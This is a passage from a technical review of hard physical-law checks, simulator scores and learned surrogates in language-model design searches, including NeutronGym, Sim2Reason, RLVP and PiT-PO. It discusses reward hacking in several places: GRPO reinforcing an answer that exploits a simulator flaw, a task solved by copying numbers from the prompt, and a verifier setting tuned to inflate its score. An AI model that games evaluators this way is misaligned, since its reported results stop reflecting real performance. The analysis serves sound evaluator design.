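The remaining option is to let a candidate break a law if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the odds that the law fails in this setting are one to a million. An experiment whose result is a thousand times more likely if the law fails raises those odds to one to a thousand. A second, independent experiment of the same strength makes them even, and a third makes them a thousand to one in favour of failure. The experiments must be independent, because repeating a measurement with the same faulty instrument adds almost no evidence. Wu's result quickly gained independent support when Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich used different equipment and found mirror symmetry broken in the decays of pions and muons.

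A simulator usually can't supply evidence of new physics. In McStas, for example, a reading above the phase-space bound always indicates a bug or noise. If the evaluator already assumes the law, rejecting every violation loses no discovery that the search could have made. A hard check risks rejecting new physics when the evaluator uses measurements of the real world.

One objection is that a law is no longer a hard constraint if evidence can overrule it. On a base-10 log scale, the example starts at −6 and each experiment adds 3. This is a raw score minus a fixed penalty, as with a soft constraint, so a search that could generate enough apparent evidence would eventually overcome the penalty.

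A soft constraint lets a candidate's score in the search offset a violation, even when some of the points come from a flaw in the evaluator. With a hard check and later review, a rejected candidate stays ineligible throughout the run, and only measurements made outside the search can reopen the case. If the law does fail, the programmer changes the check for every candidate instead of excusing one. The objection is still partly right, because high scores will influence which rejects people choose to review. If reviewers wrongly approve 1% of the false claims they see, about ten will get through for every thousand reviewed.

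## How does feedback from a simulator reach the model, and what does the model learn from it?

A simulator, unlike a hard check, returns numbers that can guide the model from one valid candidate to a better one. People describe three quite different arrangements as learning from simulator feedback.

| Arrangement | What the feedback changes | What remains when the search ends |
|---|---|---|
| The program shows simulator results to the model | The text of the next prompt | Nothing, unless the program saves notes |
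| The program turns simulator results into rewards and trains the model on them | The model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output | A different model |
| A learned surrogate takes the simulator's place | The evaluator | The surrogate, including its errors |

### Results shown during the search

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, used a language model to decide how much water a field should get each day. Their simulator is a balance equation for the water around the roots, measured in millimetres of depth:

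*S*(tomorrow) = *S* + rain + irrigation − evapotranspiration − drainage.

Evapotranspiration is the water that the soil and the plants lose to the air. Drainage starts when the soil holds more than its field capacity *F*, so the program never allows more irrigation than *F* − *S* − expected rain. Each day it goes through four steps:

1. The model proposes an amount of water.
2. The program calculates the consequences.
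3. The model sees the result and revises its proposal. This repeats until the proposal stops changing, for at most three rounds.
4. The program lists allowed amounts close to the final proposal, plus no water and a full refill. It simulates each of them over the next 24 hours and picks the one with the fewest physical violations, using cost to break ties.

The program therefore uses the model's answer only to choose where to search. In one example, the soil held 19.7 mm of water, its field capacity was 71.8 mm, and it was losing 3.8 mm a day with no rain expected. The model proposed 8 mm of irrigation, then 4 mm, then none. By the balance equation, these amounts would leave 23.9, 19.9 and 15.9 mm in the soil the next day, all above the wilting point of 10.5 mm. The feedback on the first proposal included a warning that more irrigation raised the risk of drainage, but the equation gives no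 drainage at 23.9 mm.

Not watering is reasonable for one day. But if it stayed dry and nobody irrigated, the soil water would fall below the wilting point on the third day, to 19.7 − 3 × 3.8 = 8.3 mm. Mímir decides again every morning, so it can still act in time, but a 24-hour simulation is too short to show that danger.

Liu and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure what each contributes. Their cost function is a weighted sum of irrigation, water shortage, runoff and water lost below the roots.

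| Part removed | Cost with it | Cost without it | Irrigation with it | Irrigation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from earlier seasons | 103.0 | 157.5 | 3.40 mm | 4.41 mm |
| Revision after feedback | 109.1 | 180.5 | 2.47 mm | 3.19 mm |
| Limits on the final action | 147.2 | 259.9 | not given | about the same |
| Forward simulation | 149.5 | 730.5 | 3.29 mm | 0.45 mm |

Each row uses a different part of the data, so only comparisons within a row are valid. Without forward simulation, the system watered far too little, probably because a shortage takes days to develop. Without revision, the cost rose by 65%, even though the program still simulated and ranked the final options. A better starting point evidently helps when the program searches only near that point.

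That doesn't show that a language model has to supply the starting point. In the example, a program could simulate every whole number of millimetres from 0 to the limit of 52, which takes 53 runs of a one-line formula. Liu and colleagues describe a controller of this kind but leave it out of their comparison. Mímir had the lowest cost of the methods they compared, at 101, while a standard rule that irrigates after the soil has lost half of its allowable water had 134. They don't give the weights used in the cost. Larger language models were not consistently better.

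Only the notes carry over from one season to the next. The program adds them as text to later prompts, and the model's weights never change.

A model could ignore the simulation results and rely on prior knowledge. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, where GPT-6 Astra redesigned a stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. Astra could set about 1,650 values of the shape and had a budget of 15 simulations, each taking about two hours. The results listed the strain in every bend of the mesh. When the researchers shuffled these strains among the bends, Astra expected the highest strains where the false numbers put them, and it stopped aiming its changes at the bends actually under the most strain. Astra was therefore using the results, although its first idea came from prior knowledge.

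With the true results, Astra cut the strain measure by 32%. Tosca, an industrial optimisation program, cut it by about 10% with the same number of simulations. One of Astra's earlier designs had lowered the measure by 25%. In a more detailed simulation, whose results Astra never received, this design was still 14% less strained than the original, so the gain didn't come only from a flaw in the simpler simulator.

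Other models use feedback less reliably. In *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026), seven models had to solve 105 mechanics problems by experimenting in a simulator, for example by pushing objects to find out how much friction they have. The models solved between 25% and 67% of the problems. Chan and colleagues attribute the failures more to answering too early, exploring inefficiently and using the simulator's output inconsistently than to gaps in the models' knowledge of physics.

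### Rewards that change the weights

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One widely used method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the program compares each reward *R* with the others in the group:

advantage = (*R* − average reward of the group) / σ,

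where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Ding and Do used GRPO in NeutronGym, with eight answers per group. In the main task they trained on, the model had to match the measured properties of a hidden design to within 5%. A design earns 0.25 for each of three engineering stages: valid settings, a completed run and enough detected neutrons. If it clears all three, its reward is

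*R* = 0.75 + 0.25 × min(*q*, 2), with *q* = 5% / (largest error).

The design passes if *q* is above 1. Here is an invented group of eight answers, none of which passes:

| Answers | Largest error | Graded reward | Advantage | Reward for pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25% | 0.80 | −1 | 0 |
| D, E, F | 12.5% | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 8.3% | 0.90 | +1 | 0 |
| H | 6.25% | 0.95 | +2 | 0 |

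The average graded reward is 0.85 and σ is 0.05, so H gets (0.95 − 0.85)/0.05 = +2. The update makes H and G more likely and A, B and C less likely, even though every answer failed.

If the program rewards only passes, all eight rewards are 0. Each reward then equals the average, so there is nothing to reinforce or discourage. The same happens if all eight answers get the highest reward. Ding and Do's program skips any group in which σ is below 0.001. If H alone had passed, its advantage under pass-or-fail rewards would have been +2.65, and the advantage of each other answer would have been −0.38.

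GRPO responds only to differences in reward within a group. If the graded rewards had been ten times closer together, the advantages would have been the same. This lets a weak model learn from its least bad attempt, but if one answer scores highest by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, the update makes that exploit more likely.

### Training on neutron instruments

Ding and Do trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the main task, which they call guide match. The model chooses the entrance width, exit width and mirror coating of a neutron guide so that the width and angular spread of the beam match the targets. Extra intensity does not raise the score, so the phase-space bound plays no part. Training used about 2,810 decision points from 300 tasks and took 3.5 hours on one graphics processor. They tested the model on 300 new tasks with longer guides than any in training.

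| Method | Simulations or turns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best single design for all tasks | none | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B before training | 10 | 11.3% |
| Classical search | 10 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on pass or fail | 10 | 16.7% |
| Optics formula alone | none | 27.7% |
| Classical search | 30 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on graded rewards | 10 | 76.7% |
| Classical search starting from the formula | 10 | 81.0% |
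| Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, with no training on the task | 10 | 98% and 99% |

The last row covers only the first 100 tasks, of which the trained model solved 76. A second training run with a different random seed reached 69.0%, so the seed can change the success rate by several points. On three other kinds of task, with one run each, training raised the success rate by 18 to 53 points.

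Ding and Do conclude that the model recovered the optics from reward alone, because it did about as well as a search that starts from the formula. The four-point difference between them could be due to chance. But the formula solves 27.7% of the tasks without any simulation, while the trained model solved none on its first turn. Unless the model uses that turn for a trial measurement, it seems to have learned more about correcting a design from the simulator's readings than about calculating one. A classical search with 30 simulations and no formula also solves nearly as many tasks.

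Some of what the model learned also applied to a different guide task that it had never trained on. Its success rate there rose from 18% to 34%, and the number of designs rejected before simulation fell from 73 to 20. The model had learned to propose valid shapes and then refine them.

The model solved 50.0% of a separate set of new tasks after 120 updates, 73.0% after 220 and 56.7% after 340, while its training reward kept rising. Selecting a version by training reward alone would therefore have favored the one at 340 updates over the better one at 220.

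Graded rewards improved the result by 60 points over pass-or-fail rewards in this experiment because they gave the model more groups of answers to learn from. A group is useful for training only if its eight answers receive different rewards. Each update used eight groups, of which typically five to seven met this condition with graded rewards, compared with a median of 0.33, or about 4%, with pass-or-fail rewards. The model therefore learned nothing from about 24 of every 25 pass-or-fail groups. A 4% chance of at least one pass among eight answers suggests that the model was passing about once in 200 attempts.

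But graded rewards don't guarantee success. Ding and Do trained one model on three kinds of task together, then repeated the run with only the random seed changed. The model's success rate on one kind of task was 55.0% in the first run and 2.3% in the second. In the second run, only about a quarter of the groups contained any difference in reward.

### A task that copying could solve

An earlier result looked even better, but a simple rule nearly matched it. Ding and Do had trained the same model to propose designs that deliver as many neutrons as possible within certain limits, and its success rate rose from 18.0% to 98.7%. The untrained Qwen3-32B, four times the size, reached 77.3%. The best designs sit right at two of the limits, both stated in the prompt, so a rule that copied those two numbers solved 96.3% of the tasks without a model. On 150 tasks that both attempted, the rule solved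 147 and the trained model 149.

The simulator had graded every design correctly, but the task rewarded copying as much as design, so the high score did not show whether the model understood optics. Ding and Do rejected the task and now test each new one before training. They try fixed designs, rules applied to the prompt, and solutions to other tasks. If the best fixed design might solve more than 20% of the tasks, or a copying rule succeeds, they reject the whole family of tasks.

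Even these tests missed a flaw in one family of tasks, which involved curved guides that filter out some wavelengths. No single design solved many of the tasks, but in about a quarter of them the hidden design filtered nothing, so any sufficiently transparent guide would solve them. Ding and Do found this only by noticing that successful runs kept reusing the same designs.

### Simulator runs as exam questions

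A simulator can also supply questions with known answers. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, built a system called Sim2Reason that does this for mechanics:

1. A program connects blocks, pulleys, springs and other parts at random and simulates the result.
2. It picks an object, a quantity and a moment, and writes a question such as how fast block A is moving after 3 seconds.
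3. The model answers in words and numbers, without access to the simulator.
4. The answer earns a reward if it is within 5% of the simulated value, and nothing otherwise.

Training uses the simulator's answers as the correct ones, so the model would also learn the simulator's errors. To limit this, the program cuts off a recording when an object's acceleration spikes, for example because a block has hit a pulley that the question doesn't mention.

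The program also removes questions that a model could answer correctly with bad physics. For example, a model that treats a block sliding on a movable wedge as a single lump might still answer some questions correctly. To find such questions, the program deletes one part of the scene at a time, or locks a joint, and reruns the simulation. If the answer stays the same, it discards the question. This filter removes only about 15% of questions but makes training much more effective. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 5.7% of the mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad before training, 7.1% after training without the filter and 13.2% after training with it.

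| Model | Olympiad mechanics before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% |

The test has only 77 problems, so a gain of 5 points is about four problems. All five models improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The 32-billion-parameter model's score also rose from 34.4% to 52.3% on problems from an Indian entrance exam. All five models are small by current standards, and the results don't show whether the strongest models would benefit.

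Part of the improvement from Sim2Reason is not specific to physics, and probably comes from more careful calculation over many steps. Training the smallest model on 17,000 mathematics problems instead of simulator data raised its Olympiad score to 10.0%, a gain more than half as large as the one from the simulator. Sim2Reason also improved scores on two mathematics tests.

Sim2Reason rewards only right answers, the kind of reward that failed in NeutronGym. This may work partly because the program replaces any group of answers that all earn the same reward, and keeps drawing questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. That is practical if the model is sometimes right. If the model answered 9% of questions correctly and all questions were equally hard, about half of its groups of eight would be mixed. At NeutronGym's rate of about one success in 200, the program would need to draw about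 25 groups to find each mixed one.

In both studies, reinforcement learning worked better than imitation. The 32-billion-parameter model's Olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9% when Prabhudesai and colleagues trained it to imitate stronger models' solutions. When Ding and Do trained Qwen3-8B to imitate its own successes on an early version of the guide task, its success rate fell from 40.3% to 31.3%, though a mislabelled number in the feedback may have affected that result. Ding and Do suggest that successful runs show the right move only for situations the model could already handle.

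### Surrogates that replace the simulator

Some simulations take too long to run on every candidate. In the materials search *LLEMA* (2025), a language model proposes compounds and learned surrogates estimate their properties. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation, is more accurate but takes from tens of minutes to hours per compound. The researchers used DFT to recalculate the properties of 150 candidates that had met all the requirements according to the surrogates, and 144 still met them.

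That 96% is encouraging, but it comes from a sample of all accepted candidates. It doesn't measure how well the surrogates do on the highest-scoring candidates or on those least like their training data, which are the ones a search is most likely to reach.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, show how badly a surrogate can fail there. They trained one on variants of a fluorescent protein close to the natural form, then used it to guide a search through more distant variants. The predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9. If both figures use the base-10 logarithmic scale of the underlying data, the surrogate overestimated the brightness by a factor of about 500. Liu and colleagues don't say whether a language model proposed these variants, but the surrogate's error could mislead any search method.

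Two studies of other kinds of generator found smaller versions of the problem. *Site-orbit masked twin-branch Transformer for symmetry-constrained crystal generation* (2026) compared a surrogate's predicted energies for newly generated crystals with DFT results. The average error was 0.65 electronvolts per atom for a central subset of 50 crystals, but several very large errors raised it to 2.43 for the full set. Even 0.65 is large, since researchers often judge whether a crystal is stable by differences of less than 0.1.

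In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), several methods reshaped cars until a surrogate predicted 30% less drag. A full airflow simulation showed that the surrogate's drag coefficients were off by 0.041 to 0.061 on average, with the smallest error for the method whose shapes stayed closest to the training data. For a car with a drag coefficient of 0.3, a 30% reduction is 0.09, so the errors are about half to two thirds of the predicted gain. Part of the gap is expected, because the surrogate predicted only the drag from pressure and the simulation also included friction.

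Few studies have measured how far surrogates err on unfamiliar candidates from a language model. *ShapeBench* (2026) could help, because language-model and classical optimisers use surrogates in it to search for aerodynamic shapes, and some of the results are then rechecked with full simulations.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

A search can select the worst candidate even when its surrogate is accurate on average. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a surrogate predicts 999 of them perfectly but gives the worst one a score of 101. The surrogate's *R*², the usual measure of fit, is 0.99, but the search selects the worst candidate because its predicted score is the highest.

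Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, calculated how this effect grows with the number of candidates *N*. If the surrogate's errors average zero and have a typical size of σ, the winner's predicted score exceeds its true score by at most 2σ√(ln *N*) on average. The table compares this limit with a simple case in which all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

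| Candidates | Average excess in the simple case | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 3.0σ |
| 200 | 2.7σ | 4.6σ |
| 5,000 | 3.7σ | 5.8σ |

Counting noise inflates the best scores in the same way, but rerunning with fresh random numbers can show that a high score was lucky. Rerunning a surrogate doesn't help, because it repeats the same error. The table also assumes that σ stays constant throughout the search, but the protein example shows that errors can grow as candidates move away from the training data.

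Ma and Zhao propose to test a surrogate in the way the search will use it. A program draws a fresh set of candidates, uses the surrogate to choose one, checks only that choice with the real evaluation, and repeats. On three machine-learning design problems, the test results closely tracked how well the surrogate later guided a search, while *R*² was sometimes a poor predictor. They also prove that a search can safely use predictions to decide what to try next, as long as its final conclusions rest only on real evaluations. A bad surrogate then wastes evaluations but can't make a false result look confirmed.

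Janus applies this rule to language-model search. A language model writes short programs that stand in for the evaluator, and Janus calibrates them against real results. Janus uses these stand-ins only to choose which candidates to evaluate first. No candidate can become a parent or the reported winner without a real evaluation, which in these experiments means a run of the full simulator. Across five tasks, including battery charging and the control of a chemical reactor, Janus needed 17% to 83% fewer real evaluations (59% on average) than a search without stand-ins to reach nearly the same improvement. A conventional surrogate, fitted to numerical summaries of each candidate's code, did worse than no surrogate on four of the five tasks.

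## Do hard checks or simulator scores work better, and how are they combined?

Hard checks are better at keeping out impossible candidates, and simulator scores are better at improving possible ones, so many systems use both. No published experiment appears to replace a conservation check with simulator feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the comparison below relies on the cases described so far, and on reasoning where they give no evidence.

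| | Hard check | Simulator score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed in advance | The law, its conditions and the boundary of the system | How every relevant part of the system behaves | The heat pump; the solar panels, whose simulator left out weight |
| Cost per candidate | Usually milliseconds, but difficult algebra can run for minutes | From a fraction of a second to hours | FISolver's 300-second limit; two hours per stent simulation; the milliseconds are an estimate |
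| Information for the model | Valid or invalid, plus the size of the violation if the program reports it | A ranking, including among valid candidates | PHACT's rejection messages; NeutronGym's graded rewards |
| Errors missed | Anything that leaves the totals unchanged | Effects that the simulator omits or calculates wrongly | Gravity falling as 1/*r*^2.1; panels that floated or shared the same light |
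| Ways to exploit it | Give the check false inputs | Find designs for which the simulator is wrong | The chirp-mass certificates; the solar panels |
| Response to a new phenomenon | Rejects it if it breaks the law | Can't reproduce it if the program assumes the old law | Beta decay; for the simulator, reasoning |

A score can also be exploited without any strange design. In *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, Oikonomou and Raonic (2026) kept the simulated data, the candidate equations and the verifier fixed, and varied only how finely the verifier sampled the data. Coarse sampling produced large mismatches, and the score rewarded confident rejections with them. With the highest-scoring sampling, the verifier classified the true law as missing in all 1,500 cases where that law was among the candidates.

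### Rejecting and ranking

Programmers choose where a number comes from, such as a formula or a simulation. They choose separately whether the program uses that number to reject candidates or to rank them.

A program can reject candidates based on a simulation. *MLIPilot* (2026) describes a search for neural networks that calculate the forces between atoms. Some networks predicted energies and forces acceptably but became unstable when used to simulate motion. The program rejected them because their drift was more than four times the target.

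Explicit rules can also guide a search without a simulator, if the program counts the violations. In *Autonomous agentic design for photonics* (Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to connect 32 contacts on a chip to pads at its edge. The first layout had 192 violations, mostly crossed wires. After 27 rounds, which took under two and a half minutes in total, the layout had none.

Without such a count, a gate gives the search little direction. The "hard gate" in *DiMOS* (2026) is a soft constraint, because it applies a large finite penalty. An infinite penalty would leave the search nothing to choose from if a whole batch failed. With the finite penalty, when every candidate in a batch fails the same requirement, they all lose the same amount, and the other requirements decide which one ranks first.

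### RLVP: a gate for working code and a score for physics

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, combined a gate with graded scores. They trained language models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or water depth vary in space and time. Their method, RLVP, starts by training a model to imitate standard solvers, because most programs from an untrained model fail before they produce any physics to score. It then applies GRPO with eight programs per prompt and the reward

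*R* = *V* · *R*traj · *R*phys.

- *V* is validity. It is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in an array of the right shape, and 0 otherwise.
- *R*traj is accuracy. It equals exp(−*e*/0.05), where *e* is the program's error relative to a trusted reference solution.
- *R*phys is consistency with the equation. The verifier inserts the solution into the equation and measures the residual ρ. The reference solution has a residual too, ρref, because it is also a numerical approximation. With *d* = |ρ − ρref|/ρref, the factor is exp(−*d*/2).

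Suppose a program runs, with an error of 2% and a residual twice the reference's. Then *V* = 1, *R*traj = exp(−0.02/0.05) ≈ 0.67 and *R*phys = exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, so *R* ≈ 0.41. The table compares this program with three others.

| Program | *V* | *R*traj | *R*phys | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| Error of 2%, residual twice the reference's | 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
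| Error of 10%, residual equal to the reference's | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Returns zero everywhere | 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.61 | about 0 |

The second program ranks above the third even though it satisfies the equation less well, so *R*phys is a soft constraint. A residual alone isn't enough, as the last program shows. Zero exactly solves many equations but doesn't take the starting conditions into account, and only *R*traj detects this.

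Each exponential can also be read as an average over hard checks with different tolerances. If a program drew its tolerance at random from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, a solution with error *e* would pass with probability exp(−*e*/0.05). The reward therefore gives partial credit to a solution that would pass a lenient check but fail a strict one.

Cai and colleagues report that their hybrid reward beat validity alone by 8 to 13 percentage points and cut the error by 38%. But the experiment behind these figures compared *V* with *V* · *R*traj and left out *R*phys. The last row below comes from their main results, which used the full reward. All three rows are for a 7-billion-parameter model, and a program counts as successful if its error is at most 1%.

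| Reward | Training equations, one attempt | Training equations, best of eight | New equations, one attempt | New equations, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 58% | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| *V* · *R*traj | 71% | 84% | 10% | 33% |
| *V* · *R*traj · *R*phys | 68% | 83% | 11% | 57% |

On the eight families of equations used in training, *R*phys made no visible difference. That is plausible, because a solution that matches the reference closely will usually have a similar residual. On ten new equations, the success rate with eight attempts was 24 points higher with the full reward. This may be a real benefit, but the gap amounts to two or three equations, and the two figures don't come from a controlled comparison. Results on these equations also vary a lot. The 14-billion-parameter model's success rate with eight attempts fell from 60% to 50% during reinforcement learning.

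None of this tests a conservation gate, because RLVP's only gate checks whether the code works, and the physics enters as a graded score. A conservation gate would have been possible for some of the equations. One of them moves a wave around a closed loop without changing its shape, so the total amount of the quantity stays constant. A gate on that total would reject a program that lost some of the wave but pass one that moved it at the wrong speed. If a sine wave lags by 1% of its wavelength, the total is still exact, but the error is about 6.3% and *R*traj falls to 0.28.

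### PiT-PO: rules that a better fit can outweigh

*LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* puts physical rules into the reward for finding equations. Its method, PiT-PO, trains the language model during the search, on the problem that it is trying to solve. The reward for a formula is

*R* = −ln(MSE) − 0.005*n* − *P*,

where MSE is the mean squared error on the data, *n* is the number of variables and operations in the formula, and *P* is the physics penalty. Inconsistent units add 1.0 to *P*, and a formula that isn't smooth adds 0.5. Rules for the particular field have a weight of 0.5 each. The penalty applies only once the error has fallen below a thousandth of its initial value, so that the search can explore freely at first.

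These rules act as a soft constraint, although the paper calls them hard. The term −ln(MSE) rises by 1 each time the error falls by a factor of about 2.7, so a formula with inconsistent units outranks an equally long, consistent one if its error is three times smaller. A threefold difference is small in these searches, where errors range over many powers of ten.

A soft constraint can also keep a correct equation that a hard check would reject. One test problem is the oscillator whose true equation breaks PG-SR's damping rule and also contains the term *x* cos *x*. If a programmer had declared *x* a length, a strict unit check would have rejected the equation for taking the cosine of a length. PiT-PO recovered the equation exactly with a model of 8 billion parameters.

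In the ablations, removing the physics penalty raised the error substantially and widened the gap in error between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Removing a separate penalty on redundant terms had a similar effect. These results support including the rules, but they don't show whether a penalty works better than a gate, because no version used a gate.

PiT-PO did modestly better than LLM-SR, a similar search that never trains its model, on the largest set of physics problems, which consists of 111 textbook equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms. With the same language model, PiT-PO recovered 38 equations and LLM-SR recovered 34.

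### Experiments that change only one part

*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) compared a gate with a penalty for training a language model to write reusable solver programs whose answers had to satisfy a set of feasibility rules. With the gate, a candidate that broke a rule received no performance reward. With the penalty, each violation reported by the simulator subtracted 0.15 from a score between 0 and 1, so a candidate with a score of 0.9 and two violations still earned 0.6. The prompt, the data and the rest of the training stayed the same.

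The penalty version had an average pass rate of 57.4% over three runs, lower than the gate version's, so partial credit for rule-breaking candidates did not help. Graded rewards beat pass-or-fail rewards in NeutronGym, but they mostly distinguished valid designs by their performance, so the two results are consistent. They suggest using a strict gate for validity and a graded score for performance. But the rules in the solver experiment weren't conservation laws, and the result may not carry over to physics.

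In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) searched for formulas that approximate derivatives on a grid and conserve totals exactly. In the simplest such formula, whatever flows out of one cell flows into the next, so the total changes only by what flows in or out at the two ends of the grid.

The language model chose the structure of each formula, such as the number of neighbouring cells used near an end. Ordinary code then solved for the coefficients, and a strict verifier tested the result, including its algebra, stability and error on sample problems. De Curtò and de Zarzà kept the verifier the same while varying the information the model received about earlier proposals.

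| Source of proposals | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Language model, shown full measurements | 55.0% |
| Language model, shown an archive of varied designs | 53.3% |
| Language model, shown structures only | 26.7% |
| Language model, shown no archive | 16.7% |
| Random choices | 13.3% |
| Choices guided by expert knowledge | 50.0% |

With the same hard check, numerical feedback roughly tripled the share of valid proposals. A good evaluator score can thus help a model pass a hard check as well as improve the proposals that pass. De Curtò and de Zarzà caution that the comparison isn't fully causal, because they drew up the schedule of models and roles separately for each condition. The best formula came from a model given only structures, so a higher acceptance rate didn't guarantee a better top result.

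Feedback on individual failures seems to have helped little. After a rejection, the verifier accepted 20 of 42 repaired proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%). Of 638 impossible proposals with an identified cause, 637 failed the same condition, a grid version of integration by parts. That condition links every part of the formula, so a local repair rarely satisfies it.

The study also contains a case in which ranking by accuracy score alone would keep a formula that a hard check would discard. An existing standard formula was about 69 times more accurate than the best new one on one sample problem, but it failed the strict check. When de Curtò and de Zarzà used it to simulate heat flow, a weighted sum of squared temperatures rose by 6.6% at first, when it should only fall. With the new formula, the sum provably never rises. The standard formula is probably better for someone who needs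 one accurate answer, while the new one suits a calculation that relies on the guarantee.

### Cheap checks before expensive simulations

The usual way to combine hard checks and simulator scores is to start with checks that take little compute and simulate only the candidates that pass. Kharel and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which designed devices that guide and control light on silicon chips. One device was a modulator, which uses a voltage to write data onto a beam of light. The voltage changes how the light travels by moving electric charge in parts of the silicon with deliberately added impurities.

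For each new design, the agent went through these steps:

1. Change the shape, position or concentration of the impurity regions.
2. Check that no region is too narrow to manufacture (under 100 nanometres), that every region connects to an electrical contact, and that the zone emptied of charge overlaps the light.
3. If a check fails, drop the design without simulating it.
4. Otherwise simulate the charge at five voltages, calculate the path of the light at each, and score the result.

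Over 39 rounds, the agent's designs traced the same trade-off between efficiency and electrical capacitance that Nvidia had compiled from a decade of published modulators. The agent had not seen that compilation. The checks concerned manufacturing and basic function. None was a conservation law, but a conservation check would fit at the same point in the loop. The paper doesn't report how many designs the checks stopped, so it doesn't show how much time they saved.

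A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible saving. Suppose each simulation takes 60 seconds, and a check that takes 1 millisecond removes 70% of candidates. The average time per candidate falls from 60 seconds to

0.001 + 0.3 × 60 = 18.001 seconds.

For 1,000 candidates, that is 5 hours instead of 16 hours and 40 minutes. A check that takes time *c* per candidate and removes a share *r* of candidates saves time whenever *c* is less than *rS*, where *S* is the time per simulation. Here, the check saves time if it takes less than 42 seconds. A 1-millisecond check would save time if it removed more than one candidate in 60,000.

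The saving is smaller if writing proposals also takes time. Suppose the model needs 10 seconds for each proposal, and all rejected candidates are invalid. Without the check, the program spends (10 + 60)/0.3 ≈ 233 seconds for every valid candidate it simulates. With the check, it spends 10/0.3 + 60 ≈ 93 seconds, which saves 60% instead of 70%. In SymLang, where fitting took far longer than writing proposals, removing the typed grammar made runs 4.2 times as long.

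The time per valid candidate barely reflects the harm from false rejects. If the check also rejected a tenth of the valid candidates, that time would rise only from 93 to 97 seconds, but the rejected designs might include the best one.

PiT-PO screens candidates differently when checking a rule requires a simulation. In one task, it searched for a formula for the stresses in turbulent air flowing over a series of hills. The program tested every formula for its fit to the data and for whether the stresses were physically possible, a check that takes little compute. Three other rules, including one on the production of turbulent energy, needed results from a fluid simulation, so the program applied them only when a formula fit the data better than all earlier ones.

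This saves many simulations, but whether a formula gets the full set of checks then depends on its fit. If the formula with the best fit so far breaks the rules that take more computation to check, a valid formula with a slightly worse fit is never tested against those rules. Checking formulas before the simulation avoids this problem, but only rules that don't depend on simulated results can be checked that early.

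Screening candidates also can't correct a faulty simulation. When Kharel and colleagues' agent first tried to reproduce a published modulator, it calculated an electrical impedance of about 15 ohms, but the published value was about 48. The simulation had followed the wrong type of wave and counted part of the device's electrical load twice. The agent identified both problems in its notes, but an engineer had to correct them and make three other changes to the set-up.

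The later search was limited to 200 simulations, and three layers of checks came before each one. The first covered manufacturing rules, and the second kept the materials and process fixed. The third tested the simulation's set-up, for example whether the point where the signal enters was far enough from the absorbing edge of the simulated region.
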